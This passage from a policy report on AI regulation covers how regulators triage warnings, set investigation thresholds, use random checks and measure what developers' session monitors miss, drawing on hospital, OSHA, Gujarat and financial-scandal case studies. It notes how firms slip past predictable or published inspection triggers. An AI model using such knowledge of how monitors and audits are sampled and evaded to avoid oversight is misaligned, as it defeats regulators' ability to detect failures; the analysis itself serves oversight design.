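The assessors do better than bank supervisors on publication, and may have more technical skill than any of the government bodies. Their weakness is that they depend on the company's consent. OpenAI approves the individual members of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can take disagreements to executives and the board's safety committee, but to nobody outside the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Supervisors have less reason to worry about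 this because they can order changes, but they can fail to use that power, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank. Its supervisors had identified many of its problems before it collapsed in 2023.

A regulator can benefit from the voluntary programs without running them. Transluce's agreement requires a public account of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and a regulator with the power to compel answers could use that account to decide what to ask. OpenAI will also have the unredacted report. The AI Office could request it if it bears on compliance with the AI Act, and California's attorney general could seek it by subpoena in an investigation.

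## Choosing which signals to investigate

Data feeds, incident reports, tips, complaints and assessors can together produce more signals than a regulator has staff to investigate. Triage means deciding which signals to pursue, based on how likely and how serious the failure behind each one is. A regulator can go wrong by chasing a false alarm, which is a signal of a failure that doesn't exist. It can also overlook a real failure because no signal arrived or nobody followed it up. The share of real failures it overlooks is its miss rate.

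### How often an alarm is right

How often an alarm is right depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common serious breaches are. Suppose firms commit a serious breach in 2 percent of firm-months (a firm-month is one firm watched for one month). An indicator raises an alarm in 80 percent of the months with a breach and in 10 percent of the months without one. Out of 1,000 firm-months, 20 have a breach, and the indicator raises an alarm in 16 of them. It also raises an alarm in 98 of the 980 months without a breach. So only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14 percent, are right.

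If a regulator adds a second indicator that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, both will go off in about 13 of the 20 months with a breach and in about 10 of the 980 without one. There is therefore a breach in 57 percent of the months when both go off.

Six AI developers have an average of 1.4 breaches a year between them, over 72 firm-months. The regulator can combine the two indicators in different ways.

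| The regulator acts when | Breaches caught | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator goes off (it has only one) | 80% | 1.2 | 7.1 | 14% |
| Either of two goes off | 96% | 1.4 | 13.4 | 9% |
| Both go off | 64% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 57% |

With one indicator, the regulator gets about eight alarms a year, one of them real, and a small team could look into all eight. A regulator that used the same indicator on 20,000 care providers would get over 23,000 false alarms a year. It would have to wait for stronger evidence before acting, and would miss more breaches as a result. An AI regulator watches so few firms that it can follow up weak signals, and it should not wait for stronger evidence the way agencies that oversee thousands do.

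The 57 percent figure holds only if the two indicators are independent. Suppose that half of the false alarms on one indicator also set off the other, perhaps because both respond to a harmless software update. When both go off, there is then a real problem only 21 percent of the time. Human sources have the same problem. If a newspaper reports a rumor about a developer and ten people write to the regulator about it, the regulator has only one signal. The two people who sent the SEC 12,000 tips in one year likewise count as at most two sources.

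### When an investigation is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a failure is real, C the cost of investigating, and H the harm that the investigation would avert if the failure is real. Investigating is worthwhile if pH is greater than C, which means that

p > C/H.

Suppose it costs $20,000 to inspect a care home, and catching a serious breach averts $100,000 of harm on average. The threshold for inspecting is then a 20 percent chance of a serious breach. A single alarm, which is right 14 percent of the time, does not justify an inspection, but two independent alarms do. If investigating an AI developer costs $500,000 and catching a breach would avert $50 million of harm, the threshold is only 1 percent, so every alarm would be worth investigating. It would still not be worth investigating after a month without an alarm, because the chance of a breach is then only about 0.45 percent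 (4 of the 886 months without an alarm).

H should be the average harm from a breach of that kind, which is very hard to estimate for AI. Most breaches would never lead to a catastrophe. If one in 20 would otherwise cause $1 billion of damage, H is $50 million. If it is one in 1,000, H is $1 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. At $1 million, a $500,000 investigation makes sense only when the failure is at least 50 percent likely.

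The regulator can partly avoid this problem by starting with a cheap step. Requesting one log file and having an engineer read it might cost $5,000. Even if H is only $1 million, the threshold for that step is 0.5%, so almost any credible signal meets it. If the log makes a breach look likely, the regulator can then pay for the full investigation.

H also includes only the harm that the investigation would change. A serious fault that the developer has admitted and is already repairing may therefore deserve less of the regulator's time than a smaller fault that the developer's managers deny.

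### What false alarms do to the people who respond

Between 94 and 99 percent of the burglar alarms that police in the United States respond to are false. *Evaluation of alternative policies to combat false emergency calls* (Blackstone, Buck and Hakim, 2005) estimates that false calls cost the police $1.8 billion in 2000, and that solving the problem would free up the equivalent of 35,000 officers. In 2002, Seattle's police responded to 24,505 alarms. Only 325 were valid, and these led to 46 arrests.

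Officers have adapted to these odds. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) reports that most police departments give burglar alarms a low priority, and that those in large cities often ignore them or arrive after a long delay. Police in Southern California took two and a half hours on average to arrive. By then a burglar has usually left, so even real alarms lead to few arrests. One study of California cities found eight arrests in 16,000 responses. The lack of arrests makes the next alarm seem even less worth answering.

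Fining the owners of faulty alarms has not helped much. Clearwater, Florida, raised its fine from $30 to $50 in 2001, and alarm calls fell by only about 6 percent the next year. Since December 2000, Salt Lake City has instead required someone to confirm a break-in, in person or by camera, before the police respond. Private guards usually do this. The police responded to 9,439 false alarms in 2000 and 898 in 2001. Their average response time for the most urgent calls of all kinds fell from about 12 minutes in 2000 to five and a half in 2002.

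Blackstone and colleagues also compared Salt Lake City with a weighted combination of similar cities that had not changed their rules, and found that the new rule was associated with 26 percent fewer burglaries. They do not claim that the rule caused the drop, since the comparison uses a single city and limited data. In seven other places that adopted such a rule, false alarms fell by 7 to 97 percent.

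If nine in ten alarms from a data feed were false, officials at an AI regulator would probably adapt as the police did. They might start closing alarms without reading the logs, and they would then miss more failures even though the indicator had not changed. The quick first check serves the same purpose as the guard's visit. But a developer may want to conceal a failure, whereas a guard has no reason to conceal a burglary, so the regulator should do the first check itself, using records that the developer cannot easily alter.

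### Hospital scores that did not predict inspections

Many regulators now combine their signals into a risk score for each firm and inspect the firms with the worst scores. England's Care Quality Commission, which replaced the regulator that had investigated Stafford Hospital, introduced a system called Intelligent Monitoring in 2013. It used about 150 indicators for each hospital trust (an organization that runs one or more hospitals), including death rates, waiting times, patient surveys and whistleblower reports. A trust received zero, one or two points on each indicator. The commission added up the points, divided them by the worst possible total, and used the result to sort trusts into six bands.

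The commission also planned to inspect every trust regardless of its score, which made it possible to test the scores. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared them with the results of 103 inspections between 2013 and 2015. Inspectors found poor care (a rating of "Requires improvement" or "Inadequate") at 39 of the 50 trusts in the three high-risk bands and at 43 of the 53 trusts in the low-risk bands, a slightly higher rate. The scores were right 47.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than expected from a coin toss.

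The scores did a little better at identifying the worst trusts. Inspectors rated 22 percent of the trusts in the highest-risk band "Inadequate," compared with 9 percent of the rest. But a regulator that inspected only the highest-risk band would have missed seven of the 13 "Inadequate" trusts.

Griffiths and colleagues could not determine why the scores failed. The commission may have used other information to decide which trusts to inspect first, which could have made the scores look better or worse than they were. The indicators also described whole trusts, so a trust's average could be acceptable even if one ward was terrible. The formula may also have been at fault, because it gave every indicator equal weight even though some were probably more informative.

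Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, tested that last possibility by using a statistical model to set the weights. They fitted the model to the half of the trusts that the commission inspected first, and it reproduced all of those trusts' ratings. When they used it to predict the ratings of the other half, it was right 24 percent of the time, about one percentage point better than chance.

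This is an extreme case of overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data instead of ones that hold elsewhere. The model used 57 indicators to explain the ratings of about 60 trusts. With nearly as many indicators as trusts, some combination of weights will match almost any set of ratings. Some of the weights implausibly implied that a worse result on an indicator meant better care.

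Comments from patients worked better than the official indicators. *Wisdom of patients* (Griffiths and Leaver, 2017) used reviews of hospitals from Facebook, Twitter and a government website, and averaged each hospital's ratings over the 90 days before an inspection. Inspectors found poor care at 70 of the 80 hospitals with the worst averages, or 87.5 percent, compared with the 72 percent expected from choosing hospitals at random. The improvement is modest, and Griffiths and Leaver were testing their own system, but the result fits what happened at Stafford, where accounts from patients and relatives showed the problem more clearly than the statistics did.

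Poor care was so common that no method of targeting could have helped much. Inspectors found it at 189 of the 262 hospitals in the data. If the commission could inspect only 80, even perfect targeting would miss 109 hospitals with poor care. Targeting is most useful when serious failures are rare enough for the regulator to inspect most of the places that have them.

### How OSHA could have prevented more injuries

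Workplace inspections offer a more encouraging example. Each year from 1999 to 2014, OSHA listed roughly 3,500 workplaces whose employers had reported high injury rates for a single earlier year. When a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software chose some at random. Because this selection was random, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) could compare the selected workplaces with similar ones that were not selected. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9 percent.

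They then estimated what the same number of inspections would have achieved at other workplaces. If OSHA had used machine learning to find the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, it could have averted up to twice as many injuries as it did. Inspecting the workplaces predicted to have the most injuries would have averted nearly as many. A later article, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024), put the potential gain at up to 16,000 fewer injuries over ten years, worth nearly $1 billion.

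A much simpler rule would have captured most of this gain. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the study's estimate that OSHA would have averted 1.9 times as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces with the highest past injuries. It discusses using four years of records instead of one. A workplace can have one bad year by chance, but four bad years usually mean something is wrong. A regulator with little money for data science could start with this rule.

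These are estimates of what would have happened, not results from a program that OSHA ran. Employers might also report fewer injuries if they learned how the new system worked. But the models passed the test that the hospital model failed. When Johnson and colleagues trained them on lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to lists from 2007 to 2010, the benefits were similar. The models had over 16,000 entries to learn from, and injuries are common enough for a model to find patterns.

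### Why six developers are too few for a model

An AI regulator could not build such a model because, at 1.4 serious breaches a year, collecting 100 examples would take about 70 years, even if the regulator discovered every breach. The companies and their systems would have changed completely long before then. A model trained on the few breaches that regulators know about would very likely fail as the hospital model did, by learning the peculiarities of one or two companies. The regulator needs other ways to rank its signals, and the most important is the judgment of its own experts.

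*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured how valuable such judgment can be. Officials at the state's pollution regulator normally decide which factories to inspect. According to J-PAL, the regulator kept its usual practice for 479 of the 960 factories in the experiment. The other 481 also received extra inspections that officials could not direct at the factories they suspected.

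The extra inspections doubled the inspection rate, but factories became only slightly more compliant. Duflo and colleagues suspect this was because officials already knew roughly where to look. When officials chose which factories to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. In their simulations based on the experiment, the inspections officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The officials had poor information about how much each factory polluted, so better data would have helped them further.

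An AI regulator's experts will have had less practice than factory inspectors. They can improve faster if they record how likely a real failure is before each investigation and compare that estimate with the result. An official whose "70 percent" cases turn out to be real only 30 percent of the time will learn to be less confident. Eight alarms a year is too few to learn from quickly, so they should also make estimates for minor faults and for past cases whose outcomes they haven't yet seen.

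Regulators can also compare the developers with one another, which does not require a record of past breaches. Suppose all six report how many serious alerts their monitors raise per million hours of agent activity. Five report between 20 and 60, and the sixth reports two. The sixth company may have unusually safe agents, or monitors that miss most problems. Under its May 2025 rules, OSHA may already inspect workplaces because their injury rates are far below the industry average or because they failed to submit their figures, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA updates Site-Specific Targeting program* (2025). But comparison cannot reveal a weakness that all six developers share.

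Finally, the regulator can decide in advance that certain events will always lead to at least a first inquiry. These could include a missed filing, a monitor that was off for more than a day, matching signals from two unrelated channels, or a named employee's claim that the company misled the regulator. Written triggers make it harder for an official who knows a company well to explain a warning away. But if the triggers are public, a company can stay just below any numerical limit. The regulator could publish the kinds of events that count and record the exact numbers in a confidential, dated document, which an outside reviewer can later check against what officials did.

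### Measuring what the channels miss

A regulator that investigates alarms learns how many were false, but not how many failures produced no alarm. Malcolm Sparrow, who teaches regulation at Harvard, has written about largely invisible harms, such as fraud that its victims never notice. An agency that sees few cases may conclude that the problem is small and spend little on looking for it. It then finds few cases, which seems to confirm the conclusion. Because the victims do not know they have anything to report, the agency cannot rely on more tips and complaints to correct this and has to look where nothing appears to be wrong.

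The most direct way to find missed breaches is to check a random sample, regardless of signals. An AI regulator would learn little from doing this with whole companies. If a company with no alarm in a given month has a 0.45 percent chance of a breach that month, a regulator that thoroughly examined one such company each month would find a missed breach about once every 18 years.

A regulator can learn much more by sampling smaller units, such as individual sessions in which an AI agent carried out a task. Suppose a developer's monitor examines 100,000 sessions in a month and flags 2,000, of which 400 prove to be serious. The regulator picks 1,000 of the other 98,000 at random and has experts read them. If they find two serious cases, there are probably about 196 among all the unflagged sessions. The monitor would then have caught 400 of about 596 serious cases and missed about 33 percent.

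That estimate is rough because it depends on only two cases. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 64 percent, and narrowing that range would take a larger sample. Even if a sample contained no serious cases, there could still be some among the sessions that were not checked. As a rule of thumb, if n random checks find nothing, the true rate is probably below 3/n. If 1,000 randomly chosen sessions contain no serious cases, the true rate is probably below 0.3 percent, which still allows for nearly 300 serious cases among the 98,000 sessions.

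Random checks also showed how often auditors gave false reports in the Gujarat experiment on who pays auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which covered 473 factories. Independent technicians made unannounced visits to a random sample of the factories that still chose and paid their own auditors, and repeated the auditors' measurements. In 29 percent of cases, the auditor had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit.

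Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Nobody could have discovered this from the audit reports alone, which showed most factories complying. Auditors often charged less than the measurements cost to take, so some had probably not taken them.

Under the new system, a central fund paid the auditors, who knew that there was a 20 percent chance of a repeat measurement but not which readings the technicians would choose. In the second year, their pay also depended on accuracy, which was possible only because of the rechecks. Duflo and colleagues found that the same auditors reported more truthfully at factories under the new system than at other factories during the same period, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not from hiring more honest people.

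The regulator can also test its own channels by planting cases whose answers it already knows, as testers do with a developer's monitors. A senior official could send the tip line ten invented reports a year, each with a detail that an engineer should recognize as serious. If the tip line passes on seven and the analysts recognize five of those, the regulator is losing half of its good tips before anyone investigates. Very few people should know about the test, and the invented reports should not name a real company's employees. Planted cases measure only how well people detect the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of, so they cannot replace random checks.

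The regulator can also estimate what share of failures a channel catches from its overlap with a second channel, the same comparison that can show what share of incidents developers report. This takes almost no extra work, but both channels tend to pick up the same conspicuous incidents. Failures found through random checks make a better comparison, because the checks can find inconspicuous failures too. If random checks turn up ten failures of a certain kind and employees had reported only one of them, a lack of tips is weak evidence that such failures are rare.

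### Checks that a firm cannot predict

Random checks can be useful even though the inspections that officials chose in the Gujarat inspection experiment achieved three times as much. If a regulator inspects only firms it already suspects, every other firm has a reason to relax. Economists analyze this problem with a model called the inspection game.

Suppose a firm gains g by breaking a rule and pays a fine F if the regulator checks at that time. If the regulator checks with probability q, breaking the rule costs the firm qF on average. The firm will therefore comply if

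q > g/F.

Suppose that skipping a monthly safety review saves an AI developer $200,000, and that the fine is $1 million. The regulator must check more than 20 percent of the time to make skipping unprofitable, and it has the budget for three checks a year. If it announces that they will take place in March, July and November, the developer can skip the review in the other nine months, save $1.8 million and never pay a fine. If the regulator instead decides at random each month, with a 25 percent chance of a check, each skipped review costs the developer an average of $250,000 in fines, which is more than it saves. The regulator still makes an average of three checks a year.

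The regulator has to make a new random draw each month, regardless of how many checks it has already made. If it always stopped after three checks, a developer that had received its third in June would know it wouldn't be checked again until January. The checks also have to be reliable. If each one finds only 60 percent of skipped reviews, the regulator must check more than a third of the time, or at least four times a year.

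Once a firm complies, checks find nothing, and officials will want to spend the money elsewhere. But if they stop checking, the firm has a reason to start breaking the rule again. When neither side in this game can commit to a plan, the regulator ends up checking with probability g/F, which is just often enough to leave the firm indifferent between complying and breaking the rule. The firm breaks the rule with probability C/H, the same as the threshold for investigating, so the regulator is indifferent between checking and not checking.

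In that pattern, a larger fine lets the regulator check less often but does not reduce violations. Cheaper checks do reduce violations, because the regulator then finds it worthwhile to check even when a violation is less likely. A regulator can escape the pattern by committing in advance to a minimum rate of random checks and keeping to it even in years when it finds no violations. A legal requirement to do so would help, since an agency under pressure to save money will otherwise be tempted to cut the checks that seem least productive.

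Real firms are less calculating than those in the model, but Zou found that polluters did cut back on days when the EPA had announced it would measure. Risk scores can create the same kind of gap as a published calendar, because a hospital that knows it is rated low-risk also knows that inspectors are unlikely to come. Griffiths and colleagues suggest inspecting every hospital in turn or choosing at random, partly to show managers that each hospital matters. They cite a 2004 article in which Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood argued that too much predictability weakens a regulator's control. Random selection is safer, since inspecting in turn would still let managers guess the date.

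An AI regulator should therefore use most of its investigations to follow up on signals and set aside some for a lottery that includes every developer, even the ones it trusts. It can also choose at random what to check, so that a developer cannot prepare only its strongest department. However, a lottery is not enough when a developer gains more from breaking a rule than it would lose in fines. If breaking a rule gets a model to market a month earlier and earns the developer $5 million, a single $1 million fine would not deter it even if the regulator checked every time.

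## Warnings that were received and not acted on

A regulator can receive a good warning and still let the failure continue, as happened at Stafford Hospital. The same has happened several times in financial regulation, and official inquiries have traced what became of the warnings. In the four cases below, regulators had warnings for 16 months to 16 years before the failure became public.

### Bernard Madoff

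Bernard Madoff ran a well-known brokerage in New York and also managed money for thousands of investors. He claimed to earn steady profits by buying shares in large companies, along with options that limited his losses. But he was not trading for these investors. When one of them withdrew money, he paid with what others had put in.

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* reports that the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. Several came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst whose employer had asked him to match Madoff's results. In 2005 he sent the SEC a list of about 30 red flags. Madoff's main fund had reported only seven small monthly losses in more than 14 years, and his strategy would have required more options than the exchange had outstanding.

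SEC staff conducted three examinations and two investigations of Madoff. Examiners in Washington drafted a letter asking another regulator for independent records of his trades, but never sent it because they thought the records would take too long to review. Examiners in New York started another examination without knowing about the one in Washington, and learned of it from Madoff.

Investigators came closest to catching Madoff in May 2006, when he gave them the number of his account at the Depository Trust Company, which holds shares on behalf of brokers. He later told the inspector general that he had expected them to check the account and catch him within days, but they never checked it. The account held less than $24 million of the shares in question, while he was claiming to hold billions. The investigation ended after he agreed to register as an investment adviser.

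Madoff confessed in December 2008, when customers asked for more money than he had. They had lost more than $17 billion of the money they had invested. The SEC had read the complaints and questioned Madoff, but had not asked anyone else whether the shares existed.

### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold bonds to the British public and said it would lend the proceeds to small businesses. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, had authorized LCF for consumer credit work, from which LCF earned nothing. LCF did not need permission to issue its own bonds, so its main business lay outside what the FCA calls its perimeter. LCF advertised its authorization anyway, and many investors took this as a sign that the bonds were safe.

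The official inquiry, led by the retired judge Elizabeth Gloster, counted at least 15 calls from one person to the FCA's helpline between July 2016 and February 2018 (Gloster, 2020, *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation*). The caller suspected that LCF was a pyramid scheme. LCF claimed to have lent to 160 companies, but its public accounts suggested that its income was £14,000 and that it had lent mainly to one company, which had links to LCF. In later calls, they warned that LCF was paying interest out of new investors' money.

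Helpline staff passed on only three of these calls. One led to a letter about the wording of LCF's website. Officials closed the other two cases without further action, one because it scored below the FCA's threshold. Some staff reassured other callers that LCF was reputable because the FCA had authorized it.

In January 2017 an anonymous correspondent wrote to the FCA alleging that LCF had raised £30 million and lent it to companies controlled by the people behind LCF. The correspondent called the firm "London Capital and Finance Group." After contacting a police detective, FCA staff decided that this was a different company and closed the case. They could not later show what the detective had told them. In June an official who had seen the letter approved LCF's application for wider permissions. The official had no accounting qualification and told the inquiry that fraud was principally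 a matter for the police.

Another FCA team objected to LCF's advertisements six times between January 2016 and August 2017. The team handled each breach separately and never referred the firm for a wider review.

The FCA made progress on LCF only after someone with accounting training read the firm's figures. In September 2018, staff reviewing a draft prospectus, one of them a qualified accountant, noticed that LCF's loans had grown from £10 million to £130 million in about two years with no provision for bad debts. They told the supervisors, who opened a low-priority case. A month later, an intelligence officer came across LCF while researching another company. The FCA made an unannounced visit to LCF's offices on December 10.

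LCF collapsed the next month. It had sold bonds worth over £237 million to 11,625 people, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Consequences of Report Published into the FCA's Mishandling of the Regulation* (2021). If the amount in the anonymous letter was right, LCF raised roughly £200 million of this after the FCA received the letter. By autumn 2018 LCF was taking in £10 million to £15 million a month, so the three months between the accountant's warning and the visit probably added £30 million to £45 million. The FCA had plenty of information about LCF, but nobody there looked at all of it together until late 2018.

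### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported large profits from countries where it had no license, and said that partner firms handled the business there. In June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in trust accounts was missing.

Two bodies oversaw the accounts of German listed companies. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private organization, examined them first and relied on the companies' cooperation. BaFin, the state financial regulator, could take over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. The *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), reconstructs how FREP and BaFin handled the warnings.

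The *Financial Times* began questioning Wirecard's accounts in April 2015. In February 2016 Zatarra, a research group linked to investors who would profit if the share price fell, accused the company of fraud and money laundering. BaFin responded by investigating whether such investors were manipulating the market. FREP was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, and in September a whistleblower told it about suspicious debts on the company's books. FREP found nothing wrong, closed the examination in December, and did not select the accounts for the next three years.

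On January 30, 2019, the *Financial Times* reported on suspected forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore business. Two days later, BaFin opened another investigation into market manipulation. It asked FREP to examine the accounts, but it also imposed a two-month ban on short selling Wirecard shares (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). ESMA, which later reviewed BaFin's conduct, endorsed the ban. In April, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against several market participants and two journalists. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case against the journalists.

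That spring the newspaper also questioned whether the partner business was real, and reported that three partners accounted for 95 percent of Wirecard's 2016 operating profit before depreciation. FREP and BaFin did not add the partner business to the examination until the end of October. FREP then waited for the results of an investigation that Wirecard had commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG. In May 2020, five weeks before the collapse, BaFin still had no substantial doubts about FREP's work.

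Shareholders lost nearly everything in Wirecard, which had been worth more than €20 billion at its peak. ESMA found that BaFin's accounting team had not known about some of the relevant articles, even when they caused the share price to plunge. In one case, colleagues had a complaint that should have raised concerns about Wirecard's accounts, but they did not pass it on because they thought it mattered only to other teams.

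BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investors' association, criticized ESMA for not examining how BaFin had handled the press warnings. This is only partly fair, because ESMA did fault both bodies for overlooking press reports when they chose which accounts to examine. But ESMA limited its review to financial reporting, so it largely left out the short-selling ban and the complaint against the journalists.

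### Silicon Valley Bank

At Silicon Valley Bank, the regulator wrote the warnings itself. The bank served technology start-ups and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits exceeded the insured limit, so customers had reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had invested much of that money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

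In November 2021, Federal Reserve supervisors issued six findings about Silicon Valley Bank's ability to cope with sudden withdrawals. They added three about its management and risk controls in May 2022. In August they lowered its rating and began preparing a memorandum of understanding that would commit the bank to improvements, which was still unfinished when the bank failed seven months later. They did not issue a finding on how it managed interest-rate risk until November 2022, although rates had been rising since March. When it failed, the bank had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

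On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after. The first official estimate of the cost to the deposit insurance fund was about $20 billion.

Announcing its own review, the Federal Reserve Board (2023) acknowledged that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew. When they did identify problems, they did not escalate them enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

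### Why officials did not act

| Case | First warning | Failure exposed | Time between | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | June 1992 | December 2008 | 16 years | Checking his claims with an outside source |
| LCF | July 2016 | December 2018 | 29 months | Considering the warnings together |
| Wirecard | April 2015 | June 2020 | 5 years | Getting allegations to the accounting examiners and following them up |
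| Silicon Valley Bank | November 2021 | March 2023 | 16 months | Making the bank fix known problems |

In the first three cases, several people handled the warnings, but none was responsible for the outcome. The FCA official who approved LCF's application thought the supervisors should respond to the anonymous letter, while the supervisors thought it was mainly a matter for the police. BaFin and FREP each misunderstood what the other could do about suspected fraud. An official who isn't responsible for the outcome can pass a warning on, or assume that a colleague is dealing with it, and feel that the job is done.

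Lack of expertise helps explain the failures at the SEC and the FCA. The SEC's Washington team concentrated on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers' orders, because that was the offense it knew best. Lack of expertise explains the Wirecard case less well, since ESMA judged that BaFin and FREP both had highly skilled staff and enough people for the case.

Officials can also dismiss a warning because it seems to fall outside their remit. In July 2018 an FCA supervisor closed a case about LCF after noting that the concerns related to its unregulated activities. But the FCA had the power to act against an authorized firm over such activities, especially if it suspected fraud. Officials who oversee AI developers could easily make the same mistake with a tip about a break-in that is not a reportable incident, even if the tip shows that the developer has broken its own safety framework.

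Madoff was protected by his reputation as a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market. SEC investigators gave less weight to Markopolos's warnings because he was neither an insider nor a customer. Wirecard had joined Germany's main share index, and some of its critics were betting against it. Those bets were a reason to check the critics' claims but not to dismiss them. A short seller risks money on an accusation, which makes it more credible, but can also profit from a false rumor by closing the bet before anyone disproves it.

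Some officials were waiting for proof. BaFin could take over an examination only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work, but it depended on FREP for the information that might have raised those doubts. Both bodies had to notify prosecutors if they suspected a crime, but they believed this required strong evidence, and ESMA thought they might lack the powers to gather it. At the Federal Reserve, staff described pressure to meet a higher burden of proof before they criticized a bank. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* quotes Michael Barr, who led the review, as blaming a shift in supervisory policy.

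None of the inquiries attributed inaction to corruption. The SEC's inspector general found no improper connection that influenced the examinations, although an SEC official had been romantically involved with Madoff's niece. Some BaFin employees who monitored market abuse had traded securities related to Wirecard. ESMA considered this a possible conflict of interest but reported no sign that it had affected the case. Measures against regulatory capture would therefore probably not have been enough to prevent these failures.

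### Whether the warnings were clear at the time

Regulators often reply that such warnings look obvious only afterwards. They receive many similar warnings that come to nothing, and nobody commissions an inquiry into those. The FCA made this argument to Gloster. It had taken over the regulation of about 50,000 consumer credit firms in 2014 and could not investigate every allegation against them. Gloster replied that she had judged officials by what they knew or should have known at the time. The ESMA reviewers challenged one another to avoid hindsight bias, but admitted that they could not remove the risk of it entirely.

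The hindsight objection is weakest in the Madoff case, because investigators could have checked his holdings without knowing how the case would turn out. They had his account number, and one inquiry to the Depository Trust Company would have shown that the shares were missing.

By the summer of 2017 the FCA had more than a single call about LCF, which might reasonably have seemed unimportant. It also had the anonymous letter, repeated advertising breaches and more than a dozen calls from someone who cited the firm's accounts. The best evidence that the problem was visible is that the accountant's team at the FCA identified it from a prospectus in 2018, before anyone knew that LCF would collapse.

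Wirecard is harder to judge because its auditor had approved the accounts for years and some early accusers stood to gain from a panic. ESMA nevertheless concluded that FREP should have examined the company's accounts again between 2016 and 2018. By early 2019, journalists were citing internal documents and a law firm's investigation, which made delay much less reasonable.

The objection is partly valid for Silicon Valley Bank. Its supervisors knew of many weaknesses but could hardly have predicted that customers would withdraw $42 billion in a day. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

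These inquiries cannot establish how often similar warnings are false, because Gloster did not review the FCA's other work and ESMA did not look at other companies. But a regulator can justify a cheap first check without knowing that rate. Suppose 500 firms had each drawn at least three separate allegations of fraud, and an accountant needed two days to read each firm's accounts. Five accountants, at £100,000 each, could read them all in a year for £500,000. Even if LCF were the only unsound firm among them, the exercise would pay for itself many times over, provided that somebody acted on the result.

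### Procedures for handling a warning

Every warning needs a named owner, who does not have to investigate it personally but should remain responsible for it until someone else accepts it in writing. Under this rule, sending a letter to the police would not end the FCA's responsibility for LCF. The rule matters even more when two agencies share the work, because each could assume that the other is following up. This could happen in California, where one office receives AI developers' incident reports and the attorney general enforces the law.

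The owner should also have a deadline, perhaps ten working days, to write down a decision and the reasons for it. The owner might decide to investigate, make one specific check, or close the case. A decision to close should state what evidence would reopen the case. If the FCA official had written that the anonymous letter concerned a different company, and listed the supporting facts, a colleague could have checked the claim against LCF's public records.

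Busy officials may be tempted to close cases to meet deadlines, so someone else should review the closures. Random review alone is not enough. Staff at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) closed at least four cases about London Capital & Finance (LCF), and a reviewer who reread a random tenth of all closed cases would have had about a 34 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. The regulator should also require a review whenever it receives a third warning about the same firm. The reviewer should not have worked on the earlier cases, since officials may not want to expose their own mistakes. When the FCA acted against LCF, officials left its earlier advertising breaches out of a public notice, partly because they feared criticism for not having stopped the firm sooner.

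Automatic escalation addresses the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, where officials knew about the weaknesses but moved slowly. If a serious finding is still open after 90 days, for example, it could go to a senior official, who must either impose a restriction or explain in writing why not. This would have forced a decision on the bank's liquidity findings in February 2022, more than a year before the collapse, but on the interest-rate finding only in February 2023, which was probably too late. The waiting period should start when supervisors make the finding, because otherwise they can postpone escalation by giving the firm a distant deadline. The rule should also apply only to findings that could endanger the firm or the public, because a senior official who receives all 31 of the bank's findings at once may not notice the two that matter most.

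The regulator's file on each firm should include closed cases. In August 2018 the FCA staff reviewing LCF's prospectus asked supervisors whether they had any concerns about the firm. A supervisor checked its history and replied that there were no open cases or continuing concerns. This was narrowly accurate, because colleagues had closed the earlier cases. A useful record would have shown the calls, the letter and the advertising breaches on one page. Access to such a record should be limited, though, because it may identify whistleblowers.

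### What the regulators changed

After the Madoff scandal, the SEC created a central database for tips and an office to assess and assign them. It also tightened the rules on outside checks of whether investment advisers hold the assets they claim. The database lets an examiner in New York see a tip that arrived in Boston, which addresses part of what went wrong.

The FCA accepted all nine recommendations that Gloster addressed to it, and says it finished implementing them in June 2022. They include clearer rules for the helpline, training in spotting fraud in a firm's accounts, a policy for repeated advertising breaches, and a single electronic record with automatic alerts. None of the recommendations was for an independent review of closed cases.

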